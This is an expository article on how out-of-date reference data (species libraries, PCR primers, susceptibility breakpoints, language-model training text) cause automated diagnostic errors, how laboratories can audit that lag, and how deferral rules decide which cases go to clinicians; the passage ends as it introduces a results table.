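# Returning diagnostic cases from automated systems to clinicians when reference data are out of date

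## How automated diagnosis depends on reference data, and how those data fall behind

Automated diagnostic systems are instruments and computer programs that turn a patient's sample, image or record into a named finding, such as a disease, a species of bacterium or resistance to a drug. They are fast and cheap, and usually right on common cases. Nearly all of them rely on *reference data*, a store of earlier knowledge such as a library of known organisms or a set of labelled examples. The system compares each new case with these data and looks for the best match.

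Reference data describe the world as it was when someone compiled them. Since then, microbes have evolved, taxonomists have described new species, and committees have revised the rules for reading a test. *Reference lag* is the gap between what the reference data contain and what is now known or circulating. A system with reference lag can keep returning wrong answers with good scores, so its failures may not be visible. The practical problem is how to get those cases to a person who can recognise them.

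### From sample to answer

An automated diagnostic system measures a sample, compares the measurement with reference data, scores the match, and then releases or holds the result. MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry, which hospital laboratories now routinely use to identify bacteria, follows these steps. A technician smears a colony of the microbe onto a metal plate and covers it with a chemical matrix. A laser releases proteins from the cells, and the instrument measures their masses, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software compares that pattern with a library of patterns from known species. The manufacturer Bruker's 2022 library, one of those used in *Accurate identification of Enterococcus lactis causing bacteraemia* (2025), held 4,274 species. The score runs from 0 to 3 and rises with the share of peaks that the two patterns have in common and with how closely their peak heights agree. On the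 usual reading, a score of 2.0 or more supports a species name, a score from 1.7 to 1.99 supports only a genus (a group of related species), and anything lower gets no name.

The *deferral rule* determines whether the system or a person decides each case. In a *handover*, the system passes a case to a person to decide.

Other systems follow the same steps with different reference data:

- Gene-based tests (PCR) copy and detect a chosen stretch of a pathogen's genetic material. Their reference data are the target itself and the short sequences, called primers and probes, that must bind to it.
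- Susceptibility testing grows a microbe in the presence of a drug and reads the result against a table of *breakpoints*, the drug concentrations or zone sizes that separate susceptible from resistant.
- Genome-based resistance prediction looks up a microbe's mutations in a catalogue. Blopig's *Diagnostics on the Cutting Edge, Software in the Stone Age*, a post on a computational biology blog, argues that the catalogue matters more to accuracy than the algorithm does.
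- Learned models carry their training set indirectly, in numerical weights fitted to it. For a language model the reference data are its training text, which stops at some date, plus any documents it can retrieve.

In all of these, the score measures how well the case fits the best entry in the store, not how likely the store is to contain the right answer. This causes most of the problems. A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose score is high enough for automatic release.

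### Four kinds of lag

Reference data may lack an entry for a newly described species or subspecies. In *Update on novel, validly published, and included bacterial taxa*, Carella, Carroll and Munson (2026) counted 129 new bacterial taxa from human samples in 2025, up from an average of 78 a year over the previous three years. Most probably do not matter to a hospital, because more than 70 are anaerobes with little known clinical significance, the vast majority of them from studies of the normal microbiome. But *An update on novel taxa and revised taxonomic status of bacteria* (2025), the same reviewers' survey of the previous year, lists *Staphylococcus brunensis* as clinically significant.

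Coverage also varies widely between groups of organisms. Bruker's library for *Mycobacterium*, the genus that includes the tuberculosis bacterium, holds 182 of 201 recognised species, according to *Protein Extraction From Mycobacterium spp. for Identification by MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry* (2026). Coverage of unusual fungi is much lower. In *Comparison of MALDI-TOF MS instruments and databases*, Dutkiewicz, Garros and colleagues (2025) assembled 96 species from a Paris hospital's freezer and found that three commercial databases covered between 54% and 60% of them. *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant yeast, is the best-known organism to have been missed because of such a gap.

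**The entry's meaning has changed.** The library has an entry and the match is correct, but the label is out of date. Carella and colleagues report a proposal to merge five *Streptococcus* species into one, *S. mitis*; a library built earlier will keep returning the old names. Outdated names are mostly a nuisance, but an outdated breakpoint is more dangerous because the same measurement can count as susceptible under the old table and resistant under the new one. Match scores can't reveal either problem because the match itself is correct.

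**The pathogen has mutated where the test's primers bind.** *Reality check* (2025) describes a PCR test for N501Y, a mutation found in several variants of SARS-CoV-2. The Omicron variant carries N501Y, so the test should have been positive, but it was negative on patients' Omicron samples. Omicron had two other mutations where one primer binds and one where the second binds.

The developers had a computer check for exactly this problem, but it predicted failure only when mismatches exceeded 10% of a primer, and two mismatches in a primer of 20 letters make exactly 10%. A stricter rule would flag more harmless mismatches, of which there are many. *Using machine learning models to predict the impact of template mismatches* (2025) notes that a mismatch's effect depends on the design of the particular test. When a mismatch does cause a false negative, the error is hard to spot because the result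 looks like any other negative. A widely used test missed a chlamydia variant in Finland in the same general way.

Reference data can fall behind because of geography as well as time. *Global diversity of soil-transmitted helminths reveals population-biased genetic variation* (2025) found that variants at primer sites in intestinal worms differ in frequency between populations, so a test that is up to date in one country can already be out of date in another.

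**The patients no longer resemble the training set.** This problem particularly affects learned models. It is part of what engineers call *drift*, a change over time in the cases, or in the link between findings and diagnoses, that can make a system less accurate. The clearest demonstration used cultures on microscope slides, so it applies to patients only by analogy. Baranwal, Hasan and Vyas (2026), in *PHOEBI*, photographed 40 cultures made from six bacterial species, alone and mixed, and kept nine of the 40 out of training. The training set still included every species found in those nine.

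Eight standard image networks had F1 scores of about 0.99 or better on familiar cultures. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed species and wrongly reported ones. On the new combinations, the same networks scored between 0.435 and 0.606, below the 0.654 scored by a dummy program that reported all six species for every image. This drop could not have been predicted from their scores on familiar cultures. It was avoidable, since scores held steady for simpler methods that compared patches of each image with a fixed prototype of each species.

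A milder version of this problem appears in mass spectrometry. In *Bacterial species identification using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry and machine learning techniques* (2021), Mortier, Wieme and colleagues trained models on spectra from more than 1,000 species. The best accuracy was 96% on fresh cultures of strains from the training set and 85% on new strains of the same species.

### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

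An *ambiguous case* fits two or more known answers about equally well. A *novel case* is one whose true answer is missing from the reference data, whether or not the system notices. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, makes much the same distinction. The two kinds of case need different remedies. For a novel case, the missing data need to be added. For an ambiguous case, more data of the same kind often do not help, because the measurement itself may not separate the candidates. For example, close relatives within *Burkholderia*, a genus of bacteria, have overlapping protein spectra, and a bigger library does not distinguish them.

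Ambiguous cases often get low scores, but a novel case can get a high one. Suppose a model knows K diagnoses and assigns them probabilities p₁ … p_K that add up to 1. A common rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also uses, considers only the largest probability and defers the case if it falls below a threshold t, say 0.9. When two diagnoses fit equally well, neither probability can exceed 0.5, so the rule defers the case.

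The model has no option for "something else", so when an organism is missing from the reference data, all the probability is still divided among the known species. If the organism looks like one of them and unlike all the rest, that species may get a probability of 0.95, and the system releases a wrong name.

Library scores such as Bruker's work somewhat better, because the software scores each entry separately and the scores don't have to add up to 1. An organism unlike anything in the library scores low against every entry, and the system holds the case. A near relative of a listed species can still score high, though. Two entries can also both score well, so the software has to check the second-best match too. When a middling score came with two to four candidates, the laboratory in *Rapid and cost-effective identification of microorganisms from positive blood cultures* (2025) recorded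 only the genus if the candidates shared one, and no valid identification if they came from different genera.

How well a system recognizes a novel organism depends heavily on how much that organism differs from known ones, so published tests can overstate this ability. Mortier and colleagues trained a neural network that separated novel species from known ones almost perfectly (0.9997 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking). They point out that the novel samples came from three families absent from the training data, which may explain the result. Two of the three are yeast families, and the model had been trained on bacteria.

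An unlisted species is especially hard to detect when the reference data include a sibling species. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CUBE*, a study of insect photographs, that an unknown species close to a known one can cause confident errors. Chorlton (2024), in *Ten common issues with reference sequence databases and how to mitigate them*, warns of the same problem in genetic sequencing, where fragments from an unlisted organism may match a close relative.

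### A worked example: *Staphylococcus devriesei*

*Identification and characterization of Staphylococcus devriesei isolates from bovine intramammary infections* (Schmidt, Kock and Ehlers, 2018) describes six isolates (pure bacterial cultures) from the udders of South African dairy cows. A combination of earlier tests had failed to identify them. The team ran each isolate three times through Biolog GEN III, a system that records which sugars, acids and other substances a bacterium can use and which chemicals it tolerates. Software compares this profile with a database, computes a similarity index and names the bacterium if the index exceeds 0.5.

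All six isolates were *S. devriesei*, which Belgian researchers had described in 2010. The Biolog database held 35 of the 50 described *Staphylococcus* species and none described in the last decade, so it could not have returned the right answer. The MALDI-TOF library also lacked *S. devriesei*.

| Isolate | Name from Biolog | Similarity index (cut-off 0.5) | Result from MALDI-TOF |
|---|---|---|---|
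| AN3 | *S. haemolyticus* | 0.612 | no reliable name |
| AN19 | *S. haemolyticus* | 0.622 | no reliable name |
| AN22 | *S. haemolyticus* | 0.589 | no reliable name |
| BN7 | *S. haemolyticus* | 0.66 | *S. lugdunensis*, at a genus-level score |
| FN2 | *S. haemolyticus* once, *S. aureus* twice | 0.525; 0.646 and 0.682 | no reliable name |
| AN25 | none | 0.221 | no reliable name |

Biolog named five of the six. The choice of *S. haemolyticus* makes sense because it is one of the two closest relatives of the missing species. Schmidt and colleagues call the scores low, a sign of several mismatches with the stored profiles, but all except AN25's were above 0.5, so the system released those five names.

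Biolog gave FN2, the most instructive of the six, two different names in three runs, and the more dangerous name, *S. aureus*, got the higher scores. A cheap bench test contradicted that name by showing that FN2 did not produce coagulase, the enzyme laboratories use to tell *S. aureus* from most other staphylococci. The laboratory already had this result, but Biolog's comparison did not include it.

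MALDI-TOF's reference data also lacked *S. devriesei*, but the outcome was much safer. Presumably the species differs more from its neighbours in protein masses than in the nutrients it uses, or Bruker's cut-offs are stricter relative to that difference. Either way, the safer outcome was not due to better reference data. Sequencing several genes identified all six isolates because the public sequence database did contain *S. devriesei*. The six came from a collection of 102 isolates of the same broad type, in which *S. devriesei* was the second most common species.

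Six isolates from cows are too few to show how often this happens. Dutkiewicz and colleagues give a better idea, though they chose a difficult collection. Of 1,690 identifications across three instruments and four databases, 219 passed the threshold but were wrong, 213 of them only at the species level. They judged that most of the errors for the mould *Aspergillus* would not have changed the drug given. Accuracy in the commercial databases generally rose when they counted only listed species, which suggests that missing entries caused some of the failures. Missing entries do not explain all of them, however. The largest database covered 92% of the species, yet on one instrument 26 of its 143 species names were wrong. Many of the moulds in the collection were look-alikes that are hard to separate by any quick method.

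In a counterexample from a hospital in Shenyang, China, Nian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 2,432 isolates against the approved library of another MALDI-TOF system, as reported in *A dual-phase strategy to integrate the VITEK MS RUO database*. The system had correctly returned no name for all 32 isolates that they found to belong to unlisted species. However, the study's design favours this result. The laboratory sequenced isolates only when identification failed, a second library gave a different result or the species was rare, so if both libraries had matched a novel species to the same common relative, the error would have counted as agreement.

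The same data show that a failed identification is weak evidence that the species is missing from the library. The system did not identify 128 isolates using the approved library, but 96 of them belonged to species in that library. In 26 of the 128 cases, a technician had picked the wrong instrument mode.

### Who the clinician is

"Clinician" here covers the treating doctor, specialists in the hospital laboratory, and reference laboratories. Held cases often go to a laboratory specialist, typically a clinical microbiologist, or to a reference laboratory, rather than to the treating doctor. Reference laboratories take difficult samples from many hospitals and use slower methods that are better at telling similar organisms apart. The treating doctor knows things the other two don't, such as whether the named organism fits the patient's illness and whether treatment is working.

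Laboratories often repeat a test by another method, or against other reference data, before anyone has to judge the result. In the second phase of the Shenyang study, the approved library did not identify 179 of 3,954 isolates. Software automatically sent these to a broader research library, which identified 126. Under the laboratory's protocol, two microbiologists independently examined the colonies that gave weaker matches, and discordant or unclear cases went to gene sequencing. Nian and colleagues also want results for very rare species checked against the patient's condition.

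A repeat test helps only if it can catch the first test's error. Carella and colleagues list *Streptococcus nakanonensis* among the new species of 2025. It came from the sputum of a patient in Japan with pneumonia and was first identified as *S. pneumoniae*, the usual bacterial cause of that disease. Laboratories traditionally confirm *S. pneumoniae* by two bench tests, sensitivity to the compound optochin and solubility in bile, and the new species is positive on both.

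## Checking how out of date a system's reference data are

Biolog gave wrong names because its database lacked *S. devriesei*. Anyone who compared the database's species list with the scientific literature would have found this gap before testing any cows. An audit means making that comparison for all the reference data a laboratory or hospital relies on. It should come before any rule for returning suspect results to people, because nobody can write such a rule without knowing which results are suspect.

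### What to record

For each store of reference data, the audit records what the data are, which version is in use, what has appeared since, and which results depend on the difference. Two examples below use breakpoints from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a US body that revises its tables every year. Enterobacterales are the large group of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*.

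| Reference data | Version in use | What has appeared since | Results that depend on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meropenem breakpoints for Enterobacterales | CLSI table from before 2010 | Lower breakpoints, 2010 | Measured values of 2, 4 and 8 mg/L |
| Gentamicin zone sizes for Enterobacterales | CLSI table of 2022 | Stricter zone sizes, 2023 | "Susceptible" results with zones of 15 to 17 mm |
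| Database of the API *Listeria* test kit | Edition without *L. swaminathanii* | Description of that species, 2022 | "*L. monocytogenes*" from strains that do not break down red blood cells |
| Language model | Training text up to a stated cut-off date | Revised guidelines, including some from before the cut-off | Advice on any revised topic |

The version in use can be hard to establish because different parts of the process can use different tables of cutoffs. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Updating Breakpoints in Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* (2022), the step from a measured value to "susceptible" or "resistant" may happen in the testing instrument, in the laboratory's information system, in the patient's electronic record, or by hand.

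Titus (2022) reports that Patricia Simner, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, checked her own laboratory and found that its automated system used an old breakpoint for the drug daptomycin, while staff who read tests by hand used the current one. Other updates had passed their checks, but nobody had switched them on. The information system also listed "susceptible-dose dependent" results as "intermediate". Since this can happen in a leading laboratory, an audit should probably start from the reports that doctors receive and work back to the instrument.

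To check for newer breakpoints, a laboratory can ask the manufacturer for every breakpoint its instrument applies and compare that list with the current tables from CLSI, its European counterpart EUCAST, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The American Society for Microbiology treats a breakpoint that matches none of the three as obsolete. The laboratory can check its species library against the yearly reviews of new bacterial names by Carella and colleagues, and a PCR test's primers against recent genomes of the pathogen. Simner told Titus that the work is tedious, and it needs repeating every year.

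### How common obsolete breakpoints are

The best evidence that laboratories need such an audit comes from the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories and sends them samples to test their accuracy. In June 2019 it sent a voluntary questionnaire with one round of samples to 2,296 laboratories. The College listed the old and current breakpoints for seven drug-organism pairs and asked which the laboratory applied. *Raising the Bar* (Simner, Rauch and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of the 1,490 laboratories that replied, 1,258 of them in the United States.

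| Drug and organism | Year CLSI revised it | Highest "susceptible" value, old → current (mg/L) | US laboratories using obsolete breakpoint | Laboratories elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftazidime, Enterobacterales | 2010 | 8 → 4 | 40.7% | 18.4% |
| Ceftriaxone, Enterobacterales | 2010 | 8 → 1 | 38.3% | 17.7% |
| Meropenem, Enterobacterales | 2010 | 4 → 1 | 37.9% | 20.3% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 2012 | 64 → 16 | 47.5% | 23.9% |
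| Imipenem, *Acinetobacter baumannii* | 2014 | 4 → 2 | 53.2% | 23.6% |
| Ciprofloxacin, Enterobacterales | 2019 | 1 → 0.25 | 70.5% | 40.8% |
| Levofloxacin, Enterobacterales | 2019 | 2 → 0.5 | 70.0% | 43.7% |

The 70% figures are the least alarming, since CLSI had revised those two breakpoints in the year of the survey. The meropenem figure is worse, because more than a third of US laboratories were still using the old breakpoint nine years after it was revised, and meropenem is one of the most important antibiotics in a hospital.

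Much of the difference between countries comes from regulation of the instruments, which nearly all the US laboratories used. A manufacturer seeking FDA clearance had to apply the breakpoints current at the time, but did not have to update them afterwards. Among US laboratories, 87.7% of Phoenix users had the current meropenem breakpoint, against 63.3% of Vitek 2 users and 55.9% of MicroScan users. Phoenix had clearance for most of the surveyed breakpoints, while the other two had it less consistently. Outside the US, manufacturers could often update breakpoints without fresh approval, so an instrument's model name does not reliably show whether its breakpoints are current. For ceftazidime, 83.6% of Vitek 2 users abroad had the current breakpoint, against 61.9% in the US.

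Simner and colleagues sorted 918 comments in which laboratories explained, in their own words, why they used an obsolete breakpoint or did not know which they used. In 55.9% of the comments, laboratories said they still used obsolete breakpoints and had no current plan to update. (The paper's summary gives this as a share of laboratories, but some laboratories left several comments.) Within that group, laboratories blamed the manufacturer in 51.3% of comments, cited a lack of staff, time, money or other resources in 23.4%, and had overlooked or not known of the change in 13.3%. They expressed an outright wish not to update in only four comments. The complaint about resources is understandable because a laboratory must validate in-house any breakpoint that the FDA has not cleared for its instrument, and CLSI's *Breakpoint Implementation Toolkit* (2023) suggests using 30 isolates per drug.

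The remaining 44.1% of comments described efforts to move to current breakpoints. Nearly a third of these came from laboratories that did not report the drug, used another method or sent the sample to a reference laboratory. These are all forms of handover that work without waiting for the manufacturer.

These are self-reports, and for some breakpoints up to 12.5% of laboratories were unsure what they used. Many wrongly assumed that cleared instruments updated themselves. Simner and colleagues think the survey may understate the problem, because laboratories with obsolete breakpoints may have been less willing to answer and because accredited laboratories meet a higher standard than the law requires.

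The situation has since improved. *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024) found that between 75% and 93% of 741 hospitals reporting to a US surveillance network had adopted revised breakpoints by 2022, depending on the breakpoint. The College now requires its US laboratories to use current breakpoints, and the FDA recognised many more of CLSI's in early 2025, according to *Major updates to FDA-recognized Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute breakpoints* (Humphries and Simner, 2025). The 2019 percentages are almost certainly too high for today, but the same confusion about which table is in use could recur with the next revision.

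### One isolate, two answers

Many susceptibility tests expose a microbe to a series of doubling concentrations of a drug. The lowest concentration that stops growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. Suppose that a *Klebsiella* from a patient's blood has a meropenem MIC of 4 mg/L. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Comparison of Carbapenem-Nonsusceptible Enterobacterales and Pseudomonas aeruginosa Rates*, print both CLSI tables:

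- Before 2010, an MIC of 4 or less meant susceptible, 8 meant intermediate, and 16 or more meant resistant.
- Now 1 or less means susceptible, 2 means intermediate, and 4 or more means resistant.

A system using the old table reports the infection as "susceptible" to meropenem, so a doctor may reasonably treat it with that drug, even though the result is "resistant" under the current table. Repeating the test with the old table would give the same wrong result.

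Gupta and colleagues did this re-reading on a large scale, with stored results from 326 US facilities between 2016 and 2020. They had MICs of meropenem and two related drugs for almost 2.2 million Enterobacterales isolates. The facilities had reported 98.9% of the isolates as susceptible, and 98.4% were susceptible under the current table. Of the 33,858 isolates that were intermediate or resistant under the current table, the facilities had missed 8,973, or 26.5%. An auditor who compares only overall susceptibility rates will see almost nothing wrong, because few of these bacteria resist the drugs.

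There is less evidence about harm to patients. Gupta and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the odds of death rose by about half with each doubling of the meropenem MIC, but the studies it pooled were small and retrospective. Isabella Martin, who co-wrote the survey, told Titus that nobody had measured the overall effect of outdated breakpoints on patients.

Some old results cannot be re-read. If the lowest concentration on a test panel is 4 mg/L, the instrument can report only "4 or less", which could mean 1 or 4. Gupta and colleagues had to exclude such results, so laboratories with the oldest panels probably contributed least, and the true share of missed isolates may be higher. Results also cannot be re-read if a laboratory keeps only the word "susceptible". For this reason, Ali, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of minimum inhibitory concentration data*, favour MIC values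 over laboratories' own interpretations for national surveillance.

Where the raw values exist, an auditor can fill in the last column of the audit by re-reading them. In *Impact of Outdated Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) Breakpoint Implementation*, Goyal, Gangar and colleagues (2026) did this at a Delhi hospital that uses disk diffusion, in which a technician measures the clear zone around an antibiotic disk. They read the same zones under the current breakpoint table and the previous one.

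The effect varied widely by drug. Of 1,433 Enterobacterales tested against gentamicin, 686 were susceptible under the older table and 567 under the current one. For tobramycin in Enterobacterales, the number fell only from 70 to 66, out of 245, but in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* it fell from 326 to 240, out of 529. Nearly all the isolates no longer classed as susceptible became intermediate, which is less dangerous than the meropenem example. A laboratory with limited time would do well to start with gentamicin and with tobramycin in *Pseudomonas*.

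### Species missing from the library

Auditing a species library means checking it for missing names, and there can be many. In *Whole-Genome Sequencing-Based Re-Identification of Pseudomonas putida/fluorescens Clinical Isolates*, Tohya, Teramoto and colleagues (2022) studied 42 isolates from patients across Japan. One automated system, MicroScan WalkAway, had labelled them all "*P. putida/fluorescens*", a joint label for two related species. They ran the isolates through three more automated systems and then sequenced their genomes.

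Judged by their genomes, 30 of the 42 isolates belonged to 14 known species, and the other 12 belonged to nine species not yet described. Only one isolate was *P. putida*, and none was *P. fluorescens*. All four systems identified the *P. putida* isolate correctly, but three of them identified no others correctly. The fourth, MALDI Biotyper, identified ten isolates correctly.

The misidentifications mattered for at least one drug, colistin, which doctors hold back for infections that few other drugs can treat. Eight isolates resisted it, and five of these were *P. carnis*. Vitek MS identified all five as *P. fluorescens*, while MALDI Biotyper gave each a different wrong name. Missing library entries cannot explain every error. MALDI Biotyper correctly identified one isolate of *P. protegens*, so its library must have contained that species, but it misidentified another. The sample also came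 from a group of bacteria already known to be troublesome, and Tohya and colleagues had no clinical information to show which isolates had made anyone ill.

*Listeria swaminathanii* is a smaller case with more confident errors. It is a soil bacterium that appears harmless, but it is closely related to *L. monocytogenes*, the cause of the food-borne disease listeriosis. Carlin, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal to validate Listeria swaminathanii sp. nov. and reassign the type strain*, tested two strains:

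- VITEK 2 identified both as *L. innocua*, with 99% probability.
- VITEK MS identified both as *L. marthii*, with 99% confidence.
- MALDI Biotyper gave *L. innocua*, *L. monocytogenes* or no name, depending on the strain and the run. Three of its five runs produced a wrong name with a high score, and one of those names was *L. monocytogenes*.

The API *Listeria* kit, which tests enzymes and sugar use, also indicated *L. monocytogenes*, because its database lacks *L. swaminathanii* and the two relatives that share its profile. As with the coagulase test on the cow isolates, simple bench tests contradicted the identification. The strains did not break down red blood cells and lacked an enzyme typical of the disease-causing species. Every known strain comes from soil in the southeastern United States, so few hospitals will ever encounter the species, and the most likely harm from misidentifying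 it is an unnecessary food recall.

Researchers first described *L. swaminathanii* in 2022, but the name could not become official because the rules for naming bacteria require open access to a species' reference strain. The original strains came from a US national park under an agreement that restricts sharing. An auditor who checked a library only against official names would still have missed the species four years later. The Genome Taxonomy Database, which groups microbes by their DNA, already lists it as a separate species, so an audit should also consult a source of that kind.

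### Outdated knowledge in language models

A language model has no table or species list to inspect. A hospital can record the model's version and training cut-off, but the cut-off is a poor guide to the model's knowledge. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from successive versions of medical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, a superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time. Its wrong answers were usually the superseded recommendation, which it chose 15.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the other two wrong answers combined.

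Accuracy fell steadily as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training text than guidance that people have cited for years. An audit therefore also has to cover guidelines published well before the cut-off.

An earlier study, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), offers weaker support. It collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they judged that the drugs may help. Eight models gave the superseded verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give it about a third of the time, so these rates are weak evidence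 that the models were out of date. The models' explanations are better evidence because they often cited reviews that were a decade old.

Live search helps less than one might expect. Vladika and colleagues added the top result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each question. F1 scores rose by 3 to 16 points on a scale of 100, but the best was only 42. Guan and colleagues gave two stronger models more capable search tools, and the change in accuracy on current guidance ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 5.6. In one failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have conflicted with it.

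Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions, so the models did not have to search for it. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but it included every part of the revision in only 77.9%. Typical omissions included a condition on who should get the treatment, or a change in how strongly the guideline recommends it.

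Two clinicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, the small model that the study mainly tested. They judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect. Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly make answers more complete. GPT-5 helped to build the test and graded most of the answers, which could have biased the results, though the clinicians were if anything stricter than GPT-5.

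Even when given the right document, the best model made a clinically wrong recommendation about one time in twelve. A hospital would learn more from testing a product, including its search tool, on recent guideline changes in the hospital's own specialties than from a vendor's assurance that the product searches the web.

### Gaps that nobody has published

An audit compares reference data with published knowledge, so it cannot find what nobody has published. The Japanese isolates give a rough idea of how much an audit can miss. MALDI Biotyper misidentified or failed to identify 32 of them. Twenty of these belonged to species already named, and a thorough audit could have flagged any of those species missing from the library. The other 12 belonged to the nine undescribed species, which had no published description to find and no entry to request from the manufacturer. The undescribed share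 must be far smaller in routine work, but Tohya and colleagues warn that even an up-to-date database will always lag behind new discoveries to some extent.

An audit also cannot detect when the newest breakpoints are themselves out of date. CLSI lowered the meropenem breakpoint in 2010 partly because a new resistance mechanism had spread. In 2009, a laboratory that used the newest table and audited it perfectly would still have reported the *Klebsiella* with an MIC of 4 mg/L as susceptible. Only monitoring results and patients could have revealed the problem.

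## Setting the rule that divides cases between the system and clinicians

An audit shows which results may be wrong because of reference lag, but a rule must still determine, for each case, whether to release the system's answer or have a clinician review it first. The standard deferral rule weighs the system's chance of error against the burden of a review. It works well when the system's estimate of its own error is roughly right, but reference lag can make that estimate badly wrong.

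### When a handover is worth its cost

C. K. Chow, who had earlier worked on machines that read printed characters, published the basic rule in 1970. Suppose that a wrong report costs 100 units, counting harm to the patient and wasted treatment, and that a review costs 4 units of staff time. Clinicians who review a case still get it wrong 6% of the time. If p is the probability that the system's answer is wrong, then:

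- releasing the answer costs 100 × p on average
- handing the case over costs 4 + (100 × 0.06) = 10 on average

Handing over is cheaper when 100 × p is more than 10, so a case should go to a clinician when the system's error probability exceeds 10%. In general, if a wrong report costs L, a review costs c and clinicians err at a rate e, the rule is to hand over when

p > c/L + e

Chow's own version assigned a fixed penalty for declining to answer. Later work also accounted for the clinician's mistakes. For example, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as a penalty if the expert is wrong plus a consultation fee, as in the example above.

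Under this formula, the threshold can never fall below the clinicians' error rate. If a wrong report cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would drop only from 10% to 6.4%, because a clinician's mistake would also cost ten times as much. If clinicians erred in 20% of cases, the threshold would rise to 24%, so the system should keep cases that it gets wrong 20% of the time.

Assigning the same cost to every error is also a simplification. Most of the *Aspergillus* errors that Dutkiewicz and colleagues found would not have changed the drug given. If such an error costs 20 units, the threshold for reviewing those results is 26%, and using a 10% threshold wastes staff time.

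The rule doesn't need precise probabilities, only a correct judgement of which side of the threshold a case is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-way diagnosis with a deferral penalty of 0.2. The system can answer "positive" if the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds suit reference lag, which usually spoils only some results.

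### Learning the rule from past records

The example gives clinicians one error rate for every case, although a microbiologist may be excellent with yeasts and poor with rare moulds. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate, from past records, who is more likely to be right about each new case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the version that most later work builds on. Each record contains the measured data x, the true diagnosis y and the clinician's answer m. From these records, a computer trains a classifier h, which makes diagnoses, and a rejector r, which equals 1 when the case should go to the clinician and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise

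L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where E means the average over cases and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The loss is simply the share of cases in which whoever makes the decision gets it wrong. A review cost can go into the second term. Without one, the best possible rule hands a case over when the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the system's best diagnosis:

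P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

Computers struggle to minimise L directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute. They give the network an extra output, "defer", alongside its K diagnoses. The network divides a total of 1 among these K + 1 outputs. If q(y) is the share it gives to the true diagnosis and q(defer) the share it gives to deferring, the loss for one case is

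−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The first term raises the share given to the true diagnosis. The second raises the share given to "defer", but only on cases that the clinician got right. Minimising this loss provably leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Suppose the system's best diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right and the clinician has a 94% chance. The ideal shares are then 0.90/1.94, or about 0.46, for the diagnosis and 0.94/1.94, or about 0.48, for "defer", so the case goes to the clinician. A review cost of 4 units in 100 would cancel the clinician's advantage, which gives the 10% threshold again.

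A plain confidence threshold does not account for how well the clinician diagnoses the type of case in question. It also leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas learning to defer can change what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of patients, the larger of which the clinician diagnoses perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Training it together with the rejector, unlike adding a threshold afterwards, allows it to concentrate on the smaller group while the clinician handles the larger one.

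Joint training is difficult in practice. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest setting, in which the classifier and the rejector each divide cases by a straight boundary and some pair makes no errors. They proved that, under a standard assumption in computing theory, no fast method can reliably find a pair that does much better than tossing a coin. Earlier methods, including the 2020 loss, failed on their artificial data for this setting. They offer an exact but slow method for moderately sized problems and a new loss for larger ones. The training records are also expensive, because each needs a clinician's answer and a separately confirmed diagnosis.

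### Results on medical data

Hospitals often have confirmed diagnoses but no record of what an individual clinician would have said. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) dealt with this by assuming the same penalty for every deferral. They trained 50 networks for each diagnosis, from different random starting points, and measured the uncertainty in the group's predictions for each patient. Another network used the 50 predictions and the uncertainty measures to either make the diagnosis or defer. The table compares this method with learning to defer without the uncertainty measures, at equal accuracy on the cases that were not deferred.

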